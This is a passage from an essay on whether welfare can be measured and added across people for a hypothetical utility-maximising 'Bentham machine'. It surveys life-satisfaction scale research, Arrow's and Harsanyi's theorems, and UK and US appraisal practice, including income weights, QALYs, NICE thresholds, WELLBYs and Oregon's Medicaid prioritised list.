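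In a 2018 appendix with the same title, they then tried this on nine well-known findings and reversed all of them. Nigeria ranked first in the world for happiness when they stretched the top of the scale until happiness in the average country was as unequal as American wealth, and last when they stretched the bottom to the same degree. They also compared the harm from unemployment and inflation, the sort of question a Bentham machine would face every day. On the bell-curve assumption, a percentage point of unemployment in Europe lowered average happiness 1.73 times as much as a point of inflation. A modest stretch at the top made the two equally bad. With a stretch comparable to the inequality of American incomes, unemployment seemed to make people happier, although that estimate was not statistically significant.

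Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's ratings of their own satisfaction predict what they do. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany (1984–2018), Britain (1996–2020) and Australia (2001–2020), with about 700,000 observations. In each country, they compared people's satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next.

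In nine of the twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, employment, family and education. Many of the margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the score accounted for 9.1% of the variation and the facts for 8.9%. The widest relative gap was for changing jobs in Britain, where the score accounted for 4.4% and the facts for 2.0%. The chance of leaving also fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, and Kaiser and Oswald concluded that people seem to sense a reliable numerical scale within themselves.

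In *Discourse on measurement* (January 2025), Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues rejected that conclusion. They note that the number of Beach Boys records a person has bought probably predicts arthritis, because it is correlated with age, but nobody would call it a measure of health. The comparison is a little unfair, since we have good reason to think that people who answer a question about their job are telling us about their job. But the objection seems right about the spacing of the scale. A linear relationship between answers and resignations shows that the steps on the scale are equal only if resignations also rise linearly with dissatisfaction, and nobody has measured that. The data support the claim that people who give lower scores are less satisfied, but they are much weaker evidence of how much less satisfied those people are.

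*A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, suggests that it is better to ask how close to cardinal the answers are than to choose between "ordinal" and "cardinal". In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2026) asked 549 people in Britain and 578 in the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the eleven points on a line, spaced as they had understood them. They scored each person's spacing from 0, if the steps were equal, to 1, if a single step covered the whole distance. The average among people who passed their checks was 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, and most of their alternative methods gave between 0.12 and 0.17. However, the sliders used to place the points started in random positions, which scored about 0.3 on average.

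Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran some 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. A plausible amount of uneven spacing could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the results, compared with about 60% if any spacing at all were allowed. Precise estimates held up much better than imprecise ones. So Bond and Lang were right that reversals are possible, but the direction of most published results holds under plausible spacing. The relative sizes of effects, which a machine would need in order to add up gains and losses, were far more fragile. Losing a job reliably went with lower satisfaction, but how much income would make up for it varied substantially with the spacing.

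In the county hospital example, a small measurement error can reverse the ranking of the two sites. The machine ranked the valley above the town, by 220,000 to 200,000. Suppose its scale slightly exaggerates large gains, so that a measured gain of 10 is worth 8.5 and a gain of 8 is worth 7, while the town residents' small gains are measured correctly. The expected totals become 190,000 for the valley and 195,000 for the town. If we treat the gains as points on a scale from 0 to 10, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula gives this distortion a score of about 0.03, far below the average they found. Distortions that vary at random from person to person would partly cancel out over 100,000 residents, but one that most people shared would not. An adviser could report that the two sites are too close to separate, whereas a maximiser would build on whichever had the higher total.

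People also differ in how they use the scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 American online workers to rate their lives from 0 to 100, and also to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. Some people gave high numbers to everything, and some used much more of the scale than others. Correcting for these habits barely changed how life satisfaction varied between demographic groups, but it changed several results for anxiety. Together with a correction for random error, it removed more than half of the apparent inequality in wellbeing. The correction works only to the extent that people use the scale in the same way for circles as for their lives, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such general habits explain about three-fifths of the differences in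 scale use.

The same person's scale can also change over time. Suppose someone rates her life 7 in both 2020 and 2025, but in 2025 says that her life in 2020 was a 5. She has improved by two points on her present scale, but the survey shows no change. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2026), used people's ratings of their past to correct old American surveys for this. Reported happiness in the United States had not risen with income, but the corrected figures rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in line with national income and health. The result depends on how accurately people remember their past, and the cold-water volunteers are a reason for caution about that.

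### Would better instruments settle it?

A machine could use far more data than a survey provides, including heart rate, facial expression, brain scans, purchases and the tone of private messages. To learn which of these signals indicate that someone is doing well, it needs examples in which the answer is already known, and at present those come from what people report or choose. Kaiser and Oswald make this point about neuroscience, where researchers have to assume that reported happiness means something before they can conclude that happiness shows up in a certain part of the brain or in the bloodstream.

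An AI system trained on survey answers would become good at predicting them, and it could collect a reading every minute from people who would never fill in a form. This would remove a lot of random error, but it would not correct uneven spacing between points on the scale, because the system would have learned that spacing from the answers. If its designers trained it on behaviour instead, it would learn what people tend to choose, including the choices of people who have stopped hoping for anything better. Once the readings affected public spending, people would also have a reason to distort them.

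The history of thermometers gives some ground for optimism. As Pedersen and colleagues explain, nobody could check the first thermometers directly against temperature either. Scientists justified them gradually, by checking theory, experiment and practical experience against one another. Measures of pleasure could be justified in a similar way. If judgements of duration, corrected survey answers and brain readings came to agree on how much pleasures differ, as well as how they rank, the agreement would probably not be a coincidence. An AI system that could run such comparisons on millions of people might speed up the work. But physicists had a theory that tied temperature to other quantities they could measure, and nobody has a comparable theory of pleasure. Agreement among the measures would also not resolve the problem of Nozick's tank, since everyone inside it would register as very happy.

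## Can one person's welfare be compared with another's and added to it?

Even a machine that had measured each person's welfare perfectly on an interval scale could not add two people's numbers together, because the unit of each scale would be arbitrary. Suppose a council can pay for either a night bus or a swimming pool. Martin, who works late, gets 10 from the bus and 4 from the pool. Ruth, who swims, gets 2 from the bus and 7 from the pool. The bus wins by 12 to 11. But we can double Ruth's numbers to 4 and 14 without changing any of her preferences, and the pool then wins by 18 to 14.

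The data about Martin alone or Ruth alone don't show which scale is right for her. The machine needs an exchange rate between his scale and hers. If one unit on Ruth's original scale is worth k of Martin's, the bus has the higher total when 10 + 2k is greater than 4 + 7k, which is when k is below 1.2. The machine doesn't need the exact rate here, only whether it is above or below 1.2.

### Apples, pears and castes

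Bentham had private doubts about adding one person's welfare to another's. In a remark quoted by Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham: Ogre or Prophet?*, he wrote that the quantities stay as distinct after the addition as they were before, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". He still added them, and called the practice a "fictitious postulatum". Binmore takes his point to be about units, like comparing the temperatures of two rooms without knowing whether their thermometers use the same degrees. But Bentham's words seem to go further, because he also wrote that a gain to one man is no gain to another, which would be true even if the units matched. This is closer to the later objection that persons are separate.

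The problem of units became central to economics in the 1930s. Many English economists then believed that their science supported redistribution. An extra pound means less to a man the more pounds he has, so they inferred that it means less to a rich man than to a poor one, and that moving it from rich to poor raises total utility. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that this follows, pointing out that the premise concerns how one man ranks his own uses of money, not how strongly he feels compared with anyone else.

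Robbins concluded that comparisons of satisfaction between people are "essentially normative", meaning that whoever makes one is expressing a value and not reporting a fact. If we disagree about whether a man prefers bread to beer at certain prices, we can ask him or watch what he buys. But Robbins saw no such test for whether the man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and if we ask the two men, each may claim to be the more satisfied, though neither can look into the other's mind.

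Robbins imagined a visitor who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could be indignant, Robbins wrote, but could not show that the visitor was wrong or that we were right. Edgeworth had made a milder claim of the same kind about the Victorian upper classes. Robbins was willing to assume for public purposes that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and objected only to calling the assumption science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 comment, he described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender".

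I think Robbins overstated the case, because we have evidence for some comparisons even without a direct test. If a surgeon sets one man's broken leg without anaesthetic while another man waits ten minutes for a bus, we know who is worse off. The two men have similar nervous systems and similar reactions to injury, and if the man at the bus stop were in greater agony, his calm would be hard to explain. Robbins makes a similar inference when he proposes to ask a man what he prefers, since he has to assume that the man means by his words what we would mean. The same reasoning counts against the visitor, who has to explain why such similar bodies differ tenfold in what they feel. But the evidence is too coarse to show whether Ruth's unit is worth 1.1 or 1.3 of Martin's, and it is weaker for animals and digital minds, which resemble us less.

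### What Arrow left out

If economists could not compare people's welfare, they might still hope to combine people's rankings of the options. The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 how little this can achieve. He considered rules that turn everyone's ranking of the options into one ranking for society, and required that:

- the social ranking is complete and consistent, so that if the bus ranks above the pool and the pool above a library, the bus ranks above the library;
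- the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher;
- society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever anyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all these conditions. Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose one person ranks the options bus, pool, library; another ranks them pool, library, bus; and a third ranks them library, bus, pool. Majorities then prefer the bus to the pool, the pool to the library and the library to the bus.

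Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids such cycles, but the choice between two options can then depend on how people rank a third. Suppose three people rank the bus first, the pool second and the library last, while two rank the pool first, the library second and the bus last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the pool beats the bus by 7 to 6. If the two pool supporters now move the library to last place, the bus wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the bus or the pool is better.

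In 1970 Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result depends on excluding comparisons of welfare between people. Cardinal utilities alone are not enough to avoid it. Ruth prefers the pool to the bus by 5 units, but changing the unit turns this into 50 or 0.5, and if her scale cannot be compared with Martin's, the rule must give the same result in each case. Her utility for the library could be used to fix the unit, but Arrow did not let other options affect the choice between these two. The rule can therefore use only the fact that she prefers the pool, which her ranking already shows.

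Acceptable rules exist if people's welfare can be compared. If we can tell who is worse off, we can use maximin, and if we can compare gains and losses, we can add them up. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, cautions that even with both kinds of comparison, the available rules have to ignore a range of facts about how welfare is distributed. Sen's result helps supporters of a Bentham machine because it shows that Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding welfare, but it does not tell them how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

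### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even with an exchange rate, we would need a reason to add people's utilities and not combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took this step for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, accepted that the "naïve" sum had not survived its critics, and set out to derive a sum from weaker assumptions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his premises in terms of prospects, meaning possible outcomes with their probabilities:

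1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her meets the conditions of expected utility theory, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is now called.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

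It follows that the overall ranking matches the expected sum of everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, provided we choose each person's unit suitably.

Harsanyi proved that if a planner maximises the expected value of some score, any formula for that score other than a weighted sum of people's utilities will in some cases lead her to pick a prospect that is worse for everyone. Suppose a coin toss will give Martin 4 and Ruth 0 if it lands heads, and Martin 0 and Ruth 4 if it lands tails. The alternative gives each of them 1 for certain. The toss is better for both, since each has an expected value of 2. But a planner who scores outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person (maximin) gives each result of the toss a score of 0 and the certain outcome a score of 1, so she picks the certain outcome. A planner who multiplies the two utilities does the same.

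*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) explains how Harsanyi avoids Arrow's theorem. He considers only people whose preferences fit expected utility theory, and he drops the condition that society's ranking of two options must not depend on any other options.

Critics have attacked the premises, especially the requirement that the overall ranking fit expected utility theory. To adapt an argument from the economist Peter Diamond, if a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, total utility is the same whichever patient gets it. Harsanyi's planner therefore sees no value in tossing a coin, though most people think it fairer to give both patients a chance. Harsanyi could reply that if unfair treatment is bad for the loser, the loser's utility should include that harm.

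Another difficulty is that people can agree on a prospect because they are mistaken. Two men may both want a duel because each is certain he will win. Greaves reports the view that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about the facts. A Bentham machine could do this by using its own probabilities instead of theirs, but it would then sometimes overrule a choice that everyone concerned wanted.

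### Is it welfare that gets added?

Sen and Weymark accepted Harsanyi's theorem for the sake of argument but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The numbers it adds up represent people's rankings of risky prospects, and may not measure their welfare. Suppose everyone is cautious, so that each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of her welfare. One policy leaves two people with welfare of 100 and 4, and another leaves both with 49. A utilitarian prefers the first policy, because total welfare is 104 rather than 98, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the second, at 7 + 7 = 14 against 10 + 2 = 12. If utility and welfare differ in this way, a planner who follows Harsanyi gives extra weight to the worse off and is not a utilitarian.

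The theorem also does not settle the weights, because it requires us to choose suitable units but its premises do not determine which units are suitable. Martin's and Ruth's utilities meet every premise whether we count her unit once or twice, and the planner still chooses the bus in one case and the pool in the other. Greaves accepts this criticism. Requiring that the ranking stay the same when people swap places would give everyone equal weight, but swapping Martin's numbers with Ruth's makes sense only if they are already on a common scale.

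Harsanyi dismissed the question of whether utility is welfare. He argued that if we ought to choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of people's utilities, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to hide the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves thinks he was essentially right. On her view, when Bentham and his followers wrote about amounts of happiness, their words could have referred to any of several scales. She concludes that Harsanyi gave a vague idea a precise meaning, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity, and then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his premises.

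Greaves's view that the dispute is semantic fits Bentham's writings, which contain no unit of intensity. But it leaves open which precise meaning the builders of a machine should adopt. Skyrms and Narens's scale, based on duration, could give different results from one based on gambles. If the machine used gambles, a valley resident's dislike of risk would affect how much public money it spent on her, even in choices that involved no risk.

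### Three ways to set the exchange rate

One proposal is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1, then add up the scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It has an egalitarian appeal because nobody can gain influence by claiming to have very strong feelings. Edgeworth's aristocrats and the utility monster would both lose their advantage.

Rescaling each person's welfare to run from 0 to 1 does badly in the county's choice of a hospital site. The best outcome is a gain of 2 for a town resident and 10 for a valley resident. If having no new hospital scores 0 for everyone, both gains become 1. The expected total is then 84,000 for the town and 30,000 for the valley, which reverses the machine's original decision. On the new scale, a slightly less crowded ward counts as much as having a hospital within reach in an emergency.

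The result also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes closing the town's schools, which would leave each town resident 18 units worse off and the valley unaffected. Nobody wants this, but adding it to the list lowers the worst outcome for town residents and so reduces the hospital's relative importance to them. The valley site now wins by 93,000 to 84,000. We could prevent such manipulation by using the best and worst lives anyone could lead, instead of only the listed options, but then we would have to assume that the gap between those lives is equally large for everyone.

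Another method is to equalise variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average. This uses all the options, not only each person's best and worst. Suppose the council is considering a bus, a pool and a library. Martin gets 1 from the bus, Ruth gets 1 from the pool, and neither gets anything from the other options. Their variances are equal, so the bus and the pool tie. Then an official lists the pool twice, once with blue tiles and once with green, though neither of them cares about the colour. Rescaling each person's utilities to a variance of 1 now makes the bus worth 2.31 to Martin and the pool worth 2 to Ruth, so the bus wins. If the official had listed two colours of bus instead, the pool would have won. We could give near-identical options less weight, but someone would have to decide which options are nearly identical.

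In ordinary life we do something different, and imagine ourselves in other people's positions. Binmore cites Harsanyi's example of someone with a spare opera ticket who has to judge which of two friends would enjoy it more. Harsanyi based another argument for utilitarianism on this ability. An impartial observer chooses a society as if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so she wants the highest average utility. (The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a similar "veil of ignorance", and thought they would follow maximin.)

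Suppose the observer has to compare the lives of a monk and a racing driver. Whichever man's tastes she adopts completely, that man's life seems much better, so she gets two incompatible answers. If she keeps some of her own liking for quiet or for speed, that liking will decide the comparison. Harsanyi believed that rational observers in this position would all make the same comparison. Binmore objects that even if this is true, we do not know what comparison they would make.

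Binmore's own proposal is more practical. He thinks every culture has evolved standards for comparing people's welfare, which its members use whenever they settle what is fair, so the standards can be found by observation. A machine might be very good at this. It could study thousands of arguments over inheritances and hospital queues, and work out how much weight people give to each other's gains. But in the society of Robbins's visitor, it would find that people count one caste's satisfaction ten times as much as another's, and its builders would still have to decide whether to follow that convention.

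### A common unit without common feelings

The latest attempt to justify comparisons uses only people's preferences. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, published in August, Caradonna and Raines (2026) respond to the complaint that nothing outside two people's minds can serve as a measure for both by looking for something that changes everyone's utility by the same amount.

Suppose an extra day's holiday is always worth the same to a given person, whatever else is going on in her life. We can then scale each person's utility so that giving everyone an extra day's holiday raises it by exactly 1. A gain of 3 is worth three days' holiday to both Martin and Ruth. Caradonna and Raines generalise the day's holiday to a "virtual commodity", which can be any rule for moving from one state of society to another, so long as adding two units and then three has the same effect as adding five. For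 instance, a percentage increase in everyone's consumption can qualify if we measure it suitably. They call a set of utilities interpersonally comparable if a single virtual commodity can serve as the unit for all of them.

The definition assumes that states of society vary continuously, and that each person's utility varies smoothly with them and never levels off. Under a further technical condition, Caradonna and Raines prove that utilities are comparable exactly when, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. This fails wherever no change would benefit everyone, as seems to happen in many political conflicts. If three households are dividing a fixed stock of coal, for example, any extra sack for one comes from another, so their utilities have no common unit over the possible divisions.

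Where a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner has to add utilities if her ranking meets these conditions:

- It stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or add a constant to all of one person's utilities.
- How it orders two options depends only on people's utilities from those two.
- An option that is at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and ranks higher if it is also better for someone.
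- It stays the same if people swap utilities with one another.

The last three are versions of Arrow's conditions, though the last is stronger than a ban on dictators. The proof adapts one that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published in 1977, and the idea is simple for two people. Suppose Martin and Ruth's original numbers are now in a common unit. The bus gives (10, 2), and an imaginary policy gives (4, 8). Subtracting 4 from Martin's numbers and 2 from Ruth's leaves (6, 0) and (0, 6). These are mirror images, so if people are interchangeable the two policies must tie. The pool gives (4, 7), which is worse for Ruth than the imaginary policy and the same for Martin, so it ranks below the imaginary policy and therefore below the bus. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so the policy with the higher sum always ranks higher.

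The subtraction is allowed only because the planner's ranking is not allowed to depend on anyone's level of welfare. This condition prevents her from considering which of the two people is worse off, so it rules out maximin before the proof begins. Someone who cares about equality will reject the condition, and the theorem does not justify it.

There may also be several common units, and they can rank policies differently. For people whose preferences fit expected utility theory, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sums, the 0-to-1 scale and the product of utilities are all sums in some common unit. The product is included because adding the logarithms of utilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. If 0 is the worst possible outcome for both Martin and Ruth, the pool has the higher product, 28 to 20, while the bus has the higher sum of their original numbers,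 12 to 11. When the population is varied enough, these methods and mixtures of them are the only ones that have a common unit. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between the remaining units takes further economic or ethical considerations.

One of Caradonna and Raines's examples has three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. The third household is twice as rich as each of the others and spends 80% of its income on the first good. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in everyone's consumption, a tax on the first good does less harm than a tax on the second, with a total loss of 0.65 rather than 0.88. If the planner instead measures each household's loss in money at fixed prices, the tax on the second good does less harm, with a total loss of 1.31 rather than 1.55. Caradonna and Raines reject the money total as incoherent because these money measures have no common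 unit. But their own unit treats 1% of a rich household's consumption as equal to 1% of a poor one's, and Robbins would have called that a value judgement.

They acknowledge this limit and do not claim that their numbers reflect the "literal felicities" people experience. Robbins's visitor could agree that everyone in his country values a day's holiday at one unit and still insist that his caste enjoys holidays ten times as much as others do.

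### What data could settle

The builders might try to avoid comparing people. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose judging a change in prices by the median person's gain. They find the most each consumer could pay after the change without being worse off than before, and take the middle value. This does not require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. But suppose three people would each pay £1 for a change, and two would each need £50 to accept it. The median gain is £1, so the change goes ahead. When the alternative is to leave things as they are, this rule is close to a majority vote, and it ignores how much each person has at stake, which adding welfare was meant to take into account.

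The machine could more usefully test how much a decision depends on the exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. Suppose a safety rule would spare 100 people a month of severe pain, which the machine estimates at 50 units each, but would delay the post of 1,000 others, which it estimates at 0.1 units each. The rule would prevent 5,000 units of pain and cause 100 units of annoyance. It would still be worth having if the machine had overestimated the pain relative to the annoyance by a factor of forty, and evidence about bodies and behaviour seems good enough to exclude an error of that size. Sen called this limited kind of comparison partial comparability, and it is probably enough for many of the choices that matter most.

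It is not enough for the county's hospital. The valley site wins only if one unit of a valley resident's welfare is worth more than seven-eighths of a town resident's. A machine could calculate that threshold. It could also find out which rates people use in similar cases and whether the residents' preferences have a common unit. But none of these findings would show that the true rate is above seven-eighths rather than just below it. The machine's builders would have to choose a rate, most likely by assuming that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for welfare, as Robbins was willing to do. They would also have to decide whether to count a person's dislike of risk and whether to consider who is worse off. A machine that only advises could show the council how each of these decisions changes the ranking, but all of them would have to be settled before a ruling machine could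 choose a site.

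## How governments already put numbers on welfare

Civil servants routinely weigh one person's gain against another's loss, using rates that people have chosen. In the United Kingdom, departments that propose significant public spending must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). Its main method is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate the gains and losses to society under each option, express as many as they can in pounds, and subtract the losses from the gains.

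### Pounds as a measure of welfare

Where something has a market price, officials start from that. For things nobody sells, such as quiet, they estimate what people would be willing to pay. House prices offer some evidence, because homes near a park tend to cost more than similar homes elsewhere. Officials can also survey people, though HM Treasury considers the answers less reliable.

How much a person would pay for something depends on how much money she has as well as how much she would gain. Suppose a council can afford one noise barrier beside a motorway, and two estates, each with 1,000 households, want it. The national median income is £36,000.

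| | Richer estate | Poorer estate |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | £72,000 | £18,000 |
| Each household would pay | £300 | £100 |
| Total | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| Welfare weight | 0.41 | 2.46 |
| Weighted total | £122,000 | £246,000 |

Without weights, the richer estate wins by three to one. But a household with a quarter of the income gives up much more when it parts with a pound, so the poorer households may be losing more sleep than the richer ones. HM Treasury lets officials allow for this with a weight for each income group:

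weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The exponent, estimated in a review of international evidence, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. A pound now counts as £2.46 on the poorer estate and 41p on the richer one, and the poorer estate comes out ahead by two to one. It would come out ahead with any exponent above 0.79. HM Treasury calls this kind of threshold a switching value, and tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted figures.

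Some economists still prefer unweighted totals. They argue that a government can help poor people more efficiently through taxes and benefits, and should put the barrier where people would pay the most for it. This is a good argument if the government then makes the transfer, but otherwise the poorer estate gets neither the barrier nor the money.

In the United States, official support for income weights lasted about fifteen months. In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, with a new version (*Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4*, 2023). *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that the new version let agencies weight gains and losses by the marginal utility of income, meaning the welfare that an extra dollar brings. The article also discusses problems of data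 and modelling. An agency that uses weights needs to know which income groups will pay for a rule and which will benefit, and often it does not.

The new version began applying to proposed rules in March 2024. In February 2025, under a new administration, the budget office withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Two months later, the office's director revoked the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

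CPAC, a conservative campaign group, complained that the weights were "subjective" and applied value judgements to costs and benefits. That is true, but counting every dollar equally is also a value judgement, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to a cleaner as to a banker.

### Healthy years

Health economists can avoid this problem by counting years of life instead of money. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than death. One year in full health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at 0.5, however rich the patient is.

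HM Treasury also sets a discount for effects in the future, which Bentham left out. The rate for effects on life and health is 1.5% a year, so a healthy year gained twenty years from now counts as about three-quarters of one gained today.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to judge which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. Suppose patients on the current treatment live for four years at a quality of 0.5, and a new drug would give them five years at 0.7. Their QALYs would rise from 2 to 3.5. If the drug costs £48,000 more per patient, each extra QALY costs £48,000 ÷ 1.5 = £32,000.

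Until April 2026, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that NICE's committees normally accepted drugs below the range and rejected those above it. Within the range, they also considered matters such as how uncertain the evidence was. They would have rejected the drug in the example. The new range, which NICE announced in December 2025, is £25,000 to £35,000. The same drug now falls within it and might be accepted.

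Ministers made this change as part of a trade agreement. According to BMJ Group, Britain secured three years without American tariffs on its medicines, and the NHS agreed to spend substantially more on new branded drugs. The University of York (2024) reported that new drugs had given patients in England 3.75 million extra years of full health between 2000 and 2020 for £75 billion, or £20,000 for each one. The same money could have produced 5 million healthy years in existing services, at £15,000 each. If these figures are right, a machine that maximised QALYs would have lowered the threshold instead.

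Cross and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* that the agreement would cause 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the estimate relies on a disputed figure for what the NHS would otherwise achieve with the money, ignores benefits outside the health system, and assumes that the old arrangements could have continued.

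NICE also gives a year of health more weight in some patients than in others, instead of simply adding up QALYs. For very rare diseases, it accepts a cost of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, and it can also accept a higher cost than usual when a disease is severe or affects a disadvantaged group.

Patients also contest individual decisions. In 2024 NICE rejected Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer, as not cost-effective. Bell's *NHS U-turn gives breast cancer patients access to life-extending drug* reports that women in trials survived for around two years on it, compared with 17.5 months on chemotherapy. NICE approved it for about 1,000 women a year in September 2026, after two years of campaigning. Arab News' *AstraZeneca-Daiichi breast cancer drug cleared for NHS use in England* links the approval to the changes in NICE's methods and the trade agreement. But the manufacturers had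 also agreed undisclosed terms with NICE, so it is hard to tell what led to the approval.

### A price for satisfaction

A noise barrier might improve people's lives without doing much for their health. Gains like this can be measured in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, still referred MPs to this guidance in June.

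Suppose a trial shows that a befriending scheme for lonely pensioners raises their life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. If 500 people take part, it produces 0.2 × 2 × 500 = 200 WELLBYs. Leaving aside discounting and inflation, these are worth £2.6 million at the central value and £2 million at the bottom of the range. If the scheme costs £2.3 million, its benefits exceed its costs at the central value but not at the bottom of the range.

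The WELLBY does not need income weights because a point of satisfaction counts the same for a rich pensioner as for a poor one. But HM Treasury has to assume that every step on the scale is the same size and means the same for everyone. Research on satisfaction surveys gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

The result can also depend on the method. A study for Anglian Water, an English water company, used HM Treasury's WELLBY method to estimate the harm from sewage flooding in customers' homes at about £145,000 per property. Surveys of what customers would pay to avoid it gave about £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that the figures differ partly because the WELLBY estimate was based on actual floods, while the surveys covered hypothetical risks.

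### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to apply a formula to almost all of medicine. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, received wide publicity. In response, John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, proposed to insure everyone below the federal poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments (Bodenheimer, 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). A commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, without being able to change the order.

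The commission asked hundreds of specialists how well treatments worked and surveyed 1,001 Oregonians about how badly various conditions affect people's lives. DiPrete and Coffman, two of the plan's officials, explain in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the commission then ranked treatments by a formula that compared cost with benefit. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, gives the usual justification for dividing cost by benefit, which is that a government gets the greatest expected health benefit its budget allows if it funds the cheapest benefits first until the money runs out.

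The first list, in 1990, put treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above treatments for very serious illnesses. Capping a tooth came just ahead of surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. If a cap costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for four years, it produces 0.4 QALYs at $100 per QALY. If an operation costs $4,000 and gives a dying patient forty more years at a quality of 0.8, it produces 32 QALYs at $125 per QALY. The cap ranks higher, although the operation does eighty times as much for each patient. This ranking is correct by the standard of total health, because the price of one operation would buy a hundred caps, which together produce 40 QALYs.

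The list contradicted the judgement of every commissioner, and they abandoned the formula. They sorted treatments into 17 ranked categories. Treatments that save people from an acute illness and restore them fully came first, followed by maternity care, and treatments that barely improve anyone's life came last. The commissioners ordered treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, then moved some "by hand".

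Much of the public anger was about open rationing for the poor, which a better formula would not have removed. Al Gore, then a senator, accused Oregon of rationing health care to its poorest women and children, and the American Academy of Pediatrics also condemned the plan. Only 5% of the people who attended the commission's public forums were on Medicaid.

The state submitted its revised list in 1991. It covered more than 700 pairs of illness and treatment, of which the legislature had agreed to fund the first 587. The plan needed federal approval, which George H. W. Bush's administration refused in August 1992. Federal lawyers argued that the public survey might have biased the ranking against disabled people, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

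QALYs are open to the same objection. Suppose the public rates life in a wheelchair at 0.7. Giving a wheelchair user twenty more years of life then produces 14 QALYs, while giving someone in full health the same twenty years produces 20, so the wheelchair user's life counts for less. Bodenheimer calls the government's grounds for the 1992 refusal "somewhat questionable", and reports that some Oregonians thought Bush was afraid of being called the "rationing president" in an election year. But the objection was still being made in 2024, when *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* put the refusal letter before Oregon's legislators again.

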